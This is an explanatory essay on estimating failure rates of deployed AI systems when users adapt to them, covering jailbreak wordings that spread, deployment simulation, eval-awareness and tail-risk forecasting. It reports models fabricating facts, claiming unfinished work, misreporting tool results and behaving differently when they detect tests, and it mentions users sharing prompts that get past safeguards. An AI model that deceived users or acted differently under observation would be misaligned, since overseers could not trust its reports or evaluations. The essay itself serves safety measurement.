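# Can the risks of deployed AI systems be calculated when users adapt to them?

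## What it takes to calculate a risk

In engineering and law, risk depends on how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two (European Commission, *Article 3*). Engineers often multiply the two, as in Wiesbrock's (2026) technical report on testing automatic trains, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A failure that would cost €10,000 and has a probability of one in a thousand then carries a risk of €10.

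The probability of failure is harder to calculate for a deployed AI system, meaning one that people now use outside the developer's own tests, because some users adapt to it. Most people on a road behave much the same whether or not anyone has worked out the odds of an accident, but some chatbot users notice which requests the system refuses, rephrase them, compare notes with others and perhaps read the developer's safety figures. An *adaptive user* changes what they try in response to the system's behaviour, its safeguards or published information about it. An *attacker* is an adaptive user who wants the failure to happen. People disagree about whether data can still yield a probability of failure when some users are adaptive.

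### From a rate to the chance of a failure

Suppose a chatbot has a safeguard, a filter meant to keep it from giving out some kind of dangerous information. The chatbot receives one million requests a day. About 100 of them come from people trying to get past the safeguard, and on average one of those succeeds. The safeguard's failure rate is then one in a million per use and one in a hundred per attempt. If ordinary use doubles and the attacks stay the same, the rate per use roughly halves, but the same amount of dangerous information gets out.

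The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scores language models under three definitions: harmful answers only, then also answers to requests the model should have refused, then also gibberish. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate but barely changes Gemma's.

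A regulator or an insurer may want a different quantity, the chance of at least one failure in a given period. To get it from the rate per use, call that rate p and suppose that the uses are *independent*: learning that one of them failed does not change the probability that the others fail. Each use goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

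1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million and n at one million, the expected number of failures per day is n × p = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Failures can average one a day even though some days have none, because other days have several. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Calculating from 100 attempts with a 1% chance each gives nearly the same probability of at least one failure, since 1 − 0.99^100 is also about 63%.

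In practice nobody knows the failure rate p, so testers have to infer it from results. Suppose they send the chatbot 10,000 requests and see no failures. The rate could still be above zero. By convention, testers find the value of p at which n independent trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the solution is about 3/n, and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, known as the *rule of three*. For 10,000 requests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

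Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to that practice, warns that the rule can assign a side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The rule's upper bound is the highest rate the evidence hasn't ruled out, which may be far above the true rate. A chatbot that fails once in a million uses would pass 10,000 tests without a failure 99% of the time, yet the bound from those tests would allow for up to 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

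### What one shared request does to the sums

Now suppose one user finds a wording that gets past the safeguard about half the time. Such wordings tend to work only some of the time because a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent models the same prompts repeatedly and found failures in roughly 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output. Testers who tried each prompt only once or a few times estimated failure rates near zero. The user in the example is more persistent than those testers, repeating the request and then posting it where others can copy it.

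The first assumption to break is that failures are independent. Once a user gets the system to fail, another failure becomes far more likely, because that user will try the same words again and so will people who read about them. Suppose the long-run failure rate stays at one per million uses, but the failures arrive in bursts. On any given day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will discover a way to make the system fail, and each discovery leads to 1,000 failures that day.

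| | Independent failures | Failures in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Typical number on a day with failures | 1 or 2 | 1,000 |
| Chance of 30 days without a failure | practically zero | 97% |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* projects failures at the scale of real use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. This expected count is correct even when failures are dependent, provided that the probability is right. The 63% figure and the rule of three, however, do not hold for dependent failures. A company that watches the bursty chatbot for 30 days will most likely see 30 million uses and no failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of three in 30 million, or one in ten million, which is a tenth of the true rate. The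 company has in effect watched only 30 trials, one a day, so it can only conclude that the chance of a burst is at most about 10% per day, which is not much help.

Statisticians often assume something weaker than independence. Events are *exchangeable* when their joint probability stays the same in any order. Suppose a tester thinks a safeguard is equally likely to let through 1% or 3% of attempts. Before any test, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 2%. After one success, the 3% hypothesis is three times as likely as the other, and the chance rises to 2.5%. The attempts are not independent, since each result changes the tester's estimate for the rest, but their order doesn't matter, so the tester can keep learning from the tally alone. When users share a request that works, the attempts are no longer even exchangeable. A thousand blocked attempts followed by fifty successes suggest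 that somebody found a way past the safeguard. The same results in a random order suggest that the safeguard lets through a small share of attempts. The tally is identical in both cases, but the forecasts for tomorrow should be very different.

The choice of test requests also matters, because failures tend to be concentrated in a few requests. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of medical questions and found that a small group of questions produced most of the dangerous errors. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made an error the study classed as high-risk. The overall failure rate of such a system depends mostly on how often the bad questions come up.

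A system's *input distribution* is how likely it is to receive each kind of request. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the input distribution in testing and the one in use. Wiesbrock illustrates the effect with a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures reports an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague with the proportions reversed reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but at the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results to that ratio.

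Weighting of this kind cannot correct the chatbot's figures, because the testers never thought of the new request and measured no class that includes it. Once the request makes up one use in 10,000, the chatbot receives it 100 times a day and fails on about 50 of them. The failure rate per use has then risen from one in a million to about 50 in a million, although the software has not changed.

The rate will not stay at fifty either. A process is *stationary* when its probabilities do not change over time, and this one changes whenever the company or its users learn something. When the company blocks the wording, the rate drops, then users look for variants and it climbs again. An average over three such months may not match the rate on any day in them. Distribution shift can also happen without this kind of change. If a test set has too many cats, it is wrong in the same way every day, and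 one good correction fixes it permanently. When users adapt, the correction itself goes out of date, possibly because they have seen it.

### Where counting works

Failure rates can still be useful. Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, has one of the best records of any AI system in public use. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison from crash reports for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81% over about 50 million miles. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS also relied on mileage figures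 from Waymo.

These rates are meaningful largely because cyclists and other drivers also want to avoid crashes and do not share instructions for causing them. Statisticians know how to handle the remaining problems. For example, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. It also raises them to account for crashes that are not reported to the police.

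Even here, some of the assumptions fail. The comparison covers only surface streets, so the 82% gives no information about freeways. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on November 5, which three independent drivers would be unlikely to do. The company said nobody was hurt. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but state regulators found that the cars were still driving into construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven with technology that differs from today's. This casts doubt on the assumption of stationarity, and a larger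 number of past miles would not remove that doubt.

The risk of rare harms is even harder to calculate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the calculation also requires that there were no deaths and that, in effect, the same driver drove every mile. The 82% figure concerns injuries because they are common enough to count directly.

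Railway engineers can specify a system's *operational design domain* in advance. This is the set of conditions in which the system must work, including types of track, signals, weather, and people and vehicles near the line. Wiesbrock assigns a probability to each combination of conditions and draws test cases in proportion, so a rate measured in the tests also predicts the rate on the railway. By the rule of three, showing that a train's detector misses at most one person in a million takes about three million test cases without a miss, and Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation. The calculation depends on the fact that fog and sharp bends occur at the same rate whatever the detector's weak points are.

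Attackers look for a system's weak points, which makes its average failure rate less useful as a forecast. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in a hundred million. With equal numbers of both, the average is about one in a hundred million, which satisfies the requirement even though half the population faces twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock rejects such a system on ethical grounds. The average would still be an accurate forecast, because the mix of people the detector sees doesn't depend on where it fails. Chatbot users who want a failure, however, will choose the kind of request that fails most often.

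There are four views of what can be calculated once users adapt. The first is that recent use and well-designed tests still give usable failure rates as long as somebody keeps measuring. The second is that the probability of a failure can be worked out from attackers' goals, knowledge and resources. The third is that no single probability exists, which would place attackers' choices under what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, as distinct from measurable risk. Under the fourth, forecasters accept that people react to forecasts and try to build forecasts that stay valid when they do.

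## Estimating failure rates from recent use

Most chatbot failures happen without anyone trying to cause them. OpenAI tracks 20 kinds of bad behaviour in ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026 the four most common were stating things that the model's own reasoning had marked as untrue, claiming to have finished work that it hadn't, hiding uncertainty, and misreporting what a tool such as web search had returned. Each appeared in 200 to 330 of every 100,000 replies, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Users don't want made-up answers, so they don't look for wordings that produce them. Because these failures are frequent and nobody is causing them on purpose, their rates are well suited to being estimated by counting.

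However, a count of failures in recent use only covers models that people have already used, and a developer has to decide whether to release the next model before the public has tried it. OpenAI's usual release tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they are deliberately hard, so a 5% failure rate on them can't be converted into a failure rate per use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast the rate per use directly with a method they call *deployment simulation*.

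### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Researchers take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. They delete everything after each message, including the current model's answer, and have the candidate model answer instead. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and they add any that matter. They then finalize the instructions for a grader, another language model that flags answers showing a given behaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

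The forecast rate of hateful content for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 39.0. The researchers measure the error by dividing the larger number by the smaller, which here gives about 1.6. By this measure, forecasting half the true rate is as bad as forecasting double it.

The method's main advantage is that nobody has to assign a probability to each kind of request, the way Wiesbrock did for conditions on a railway, because a random sample of conversations already has roughly the right distribution of inputs.

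Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to distinguish from real use than many tests are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better or worse in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. All six behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so a failure rate from such tests can be too high as well as too low.

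### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 20 behaviours and three changes of model gave 60 forecasts to check. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect and registered forecasts in advance only for GPT-5.4.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the method, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000. Over that range, any forecaster who knows which behaviours are common and which are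 rare will get a high correlation.

Some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the accuracy was:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreported tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
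| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast that misreported tool results would triple was almost exactly right. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

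The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three changes of model, the rates of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no violations from any of the models and so predicted no direction. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation's one error among the large changes was predicting a fall in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

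The other rival simply assumes that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model, and the simulation did not beat it overall. To compare them, the researchers used a scoring rule, the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)),

and lower is better. On average, the best score goes to whoever states the true rate, and the penalty is heavy for calling something very rare that then happens often. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. Fabricated facts alone account for the difference, since the old rate of 267.7 was much closer to the outcome than the forecast of 127.2. Equally, the simulation would have lost by far more without its success on misreported tool results. With only 20 behaviours, one or two can decide the comparison.

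This weakens the case for the simulation but not for counting, because the rival forecast was itself a count from recent use. That forecast did well because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. A forecast of no change cannot predict the changes, which are what a developer deciding on a release most needs to know about.

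### Registering forecasts in advance

Researchers who see the results first can, even unintentionally, choose the version of a forecast that fits them. To guard against this, forecasters file their numbers and scoring rule with a public registry, which records the date. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new numbers on April 20. By then the model had been released and the forecast period, March 12 to 26, had ended, but nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21. The table shows the April forecasts.

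After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts from challenging prompts and copied the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors made the simulation look better than it was. Before the corrections, it beat the challenging prompts on eight of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.006. If the methods were equally good, a lead this large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. After the corrections, the simulation won on six of nine, with a p-value of 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis. Registration did not prevent the mistakes, but readers can see how each revision changed the score.

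Registered forecasts also can't be checked fairly if the method of measurement changes first. OpenAI now publishes simulation forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it forecast that sexual content would rise by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. But it could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to make such checks a priority. Until then, GPT-5.4 remains the main test of forecasts that the researchers fixed without knowing the outcome.

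### Why the simulator caused the largest errors

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from real use or because people send the new model different requests. The researchers separated these causes by running a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users again. Let R be the real rate, S the rate in this second replay, and F the original forecast, which used messages to GPT-5.2. Then

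F/R = (S/R) × (F/S).

The second replay (S) and the real rate (R) involve the same model and the same users' requests, so any gap between them beyond chance must come from the simulator. The forecast (F) used the same model and simulator as S but older requests, so a gap between F and S reflects the changed mix of requests. Suppose the real rate is 40, the second replay gives 20 and the forecast was 25. The simulator halved the rate and the older requests raised it by a quarter, so the errors partly cancelled.

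The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mostly from the simulator. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that their replays ran on different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI later measured a median simulator error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user.

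Simulation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and calls other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm being forecast, so a second model has to simulate those programs' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

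The realism of these replays may not last as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks that produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with its predecessor. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from several models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on its judge, which mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. When the company excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

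The small effect of the changed requests is the best evidence for estimating rates from recent use. Older public data also support this method. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with the newer models and got an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations. They could also tell which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So an outside auditor without access to OpenAI's data can get a rough estimate from requests that are two or three years old. Ordinary requests, and the ways models fail at them, seem to change slowly.

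The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. The researchers had used conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### How far the count covers adaptive users

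These figures mostly reflect ordinary use. The chatbot from the previous section received 100 attacks per million requests, so a replay of 200,000 requests would contain about 20 attacks. At a success rate of 1%, most likely none would succeed. The real sample may include even fewer attackers, because Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, access through OpenAI's programming interface and everyone who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone seeking help with a crime would have good reason to be in one of those groups.

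Replaying a conversation also leaves out how users would adapt to the new model, because they wrote their messages in response to the old one. If the new model refuses where the old one complied, a real attacker would try something else, but the simulation stops after one answer. In early experiments, the researchers simulated further turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is plausible for ordinary conversations, but attackers are probably too rare in the sample for their persistence to have made a visible difference.

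The reassuring result about changed requests has a similar limit. It compares GPT-5.2's users with GPT-5.4's users between one and three weeks after release, so it would miss a wording that somebody discovers in the sixth week. The results also show a faint sign of adaptation. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, as one would expect if users had learned to get more of it from the new model. A flawed simulator could produce the same pattern, and simulator flaws did cause most of the largest errors.

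A defender of counting can reply that the company should keep counting. Suppose the new wording from the previous section spreads until the chatbot fails 50 times in a million uses, about as often as GPT-5.4 produced extremist content. A new random sample of 700,000 replies would then contain about 35 failures, and it would give a sound estimate of the rate over the period even if the failures came in bursts.

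The audit could catch the problem even if nobody had thought to list it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they calculated that 700,000 conversations are enough to detect any kind that occurs in more than about one in 35,000. The chatbot's problem, at one in 20,000, would be common enough to detect. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour with GPT-5.4.

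But the company would then be measuring failures that had already happened, 50 of them a day. This is tolerable for rude replies, because the company can see the rate rise, fix the model and count again. But if one successful attack could do serious damage, an estimate available two weeks later is little help to whoever had to approve the release.

OpenAI calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail. For GPT-6 Astra, the company used automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and it counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, which used harmful instructions hidden in material that the model reads, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0%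 for the previous model. These are failure rates per series of attempts. Converting them into failures per month requires knowing how many people will attack, how often and by what means, which cannot be learned from replaying mostly ordinary conversations.

Replaying past conversations can't measure very rare failures, whoever causes them. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, with a sample of about 200,000 conversations from each earlier model. A replay of a million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. Even that would miss a danger from a new ability of the model if nothing in the old conversations triggers it.

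## Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe in tests

A chatbot can come close to failing a test that it passes. For example, it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A developer who knows how close each test request came to causing a failure can use this to estimate *tail risk*, the risk from cases so rare that tests usually miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the near misses in a small test to forecast failures over a much larger number of uses.

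### From near misses to a forecast

A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as giving out dangerous information. If a model gives out the information in 3 of 1,000 answers, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%, and a test that collects one answer per request will almost certainly count the request as safe.

Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. As a system receives more requests, the highest probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, where n is the number of requests they expect after release. With 1,000 test requests, they can estimate this value directly for n = 100, but they have to extrapolate for n = 100,000.

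They first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p but spreads out the very small values. A request with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, one with 1 in 1,000 scores −1.93, and one with 50% scores 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

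The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach the higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. One request in n exceeds the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, and there log S(ψ) = −log n. So −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The published formula has log n − b instead, which is a sign error.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has gone from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75, and the forecast keeps multiplying by it:

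| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p of the worst request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5% |

With the sign error, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 99% instead of 2%.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. One of its main theorems concerns the largest value in a big sample. For many different starting distributions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of only three shapes. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

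S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its position and width. When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε. So log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem does not determine which of the three shapes applies to a chatbot. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy. Drawing more requests and keeping the worst is a little like optimizing, and the prediction errors of language models fall along a similar curve as developers optimize them further. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

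### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Anthropic chatbots from 2024 and the base models the company had trained them from. A language model wrote about 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

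The line came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal forecast was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. On average the line was off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, and the log-normal by 2.4, or a factor of 250. If the line's average error covers the same forecasts as its 72% success rate, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The line's average error fell from a factor of about 100 to about 20 when the test grew from 100 requests to 1,000.

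These errors matter less than they seem to, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The researchers mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without collecting any answers. In a smaller experiment, they collected real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the information. The forecasts in that experiment were off by an average factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

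The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those companies give chatbots, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make the model choose, for example, the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal forecast.

All these models are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on eleven newer open models. They used real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5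 and 246 times the forecast. They fitted the line to tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, which probably accounts for some of the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight out to the number of requests seen in deployment. The forecasts were too high on average for four of five other WildChat scores, such as reply length. Most of these were probably too high because the scores approach a ceiling while the line keeps rising.

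The second assumption is that the test contains the kinds of request that will turn out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment in which this assumption usually fails. A small language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, but the next 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The line then described only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, roughly doubling the typical error on a logarithmic scale.

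If the common requests carry little information about the rare ones, a better formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. It worked almost as well when the test contained only mild attacks, but the training had included samples of the stronger ones, which a developer would have only if they already knew what kind of attack to expect.

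### Measuring one request with fewer answers

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test request. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to estimate that probability by counting. Measuring the probability of a fixed sentence, as Jones and colleagues did, takes less computation, but a model can give out the same information in many other words.

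Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with *importance sampling*, an established technique for rare events. They collect answers from a second model that resembles the first but gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From k answers by the second model, x₁ to xₖ, the estimated elicitation probability is

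(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the second model gives harmful answers one time in ten, and is 1,000 times as likely to give each of those answers as the model under test is. About 50 of 500 answers from the second model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the model under test is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the model under test would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

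The correction is right on average as long as the second model can give every harmful answer that the first can. The two models also need to be fairly similar, because if the second rarely gives the answers that make up most of the first one's failures, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, comparing its estimates with a count of the harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. The estimates matched the count with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could not use it on a closed model. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such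 judgments can be wrong.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers let it choose words at random in the usual way and repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the first test, but 64% on the second.

The researchers then asked a chatbot to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguard. The meaning stayed much the same, but the elicitation probability often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. To confirm the effect by direct counting, the researchers took 100 requests and collected 100 answers to each, first with the original wording and then with the worst of the 25 alternatives:

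| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting what will happen when people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the risk over many wordings. They pooled all 7,725 rewordings, measured a random 30% and used the results to predict how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. The predictions were close, but the random split made the task easier because nearly every request had rewordings in both groups.

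Importance sampling can also favour unusual requests instead of unusual answers, but this becomes unreliable when failures are rare enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied very small language models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, this kind of sampling often found no inputs that triggered the event and so estimated its probability as zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

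Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that gives estimates of zero a large but finite penalty and lets its user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Their own method usually scored better when both errors counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized much more.

### What happens when users search

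The forecasts of Jones and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues both assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues describe their attackers as "non-adaptive" and say they did not study distribution shifts.

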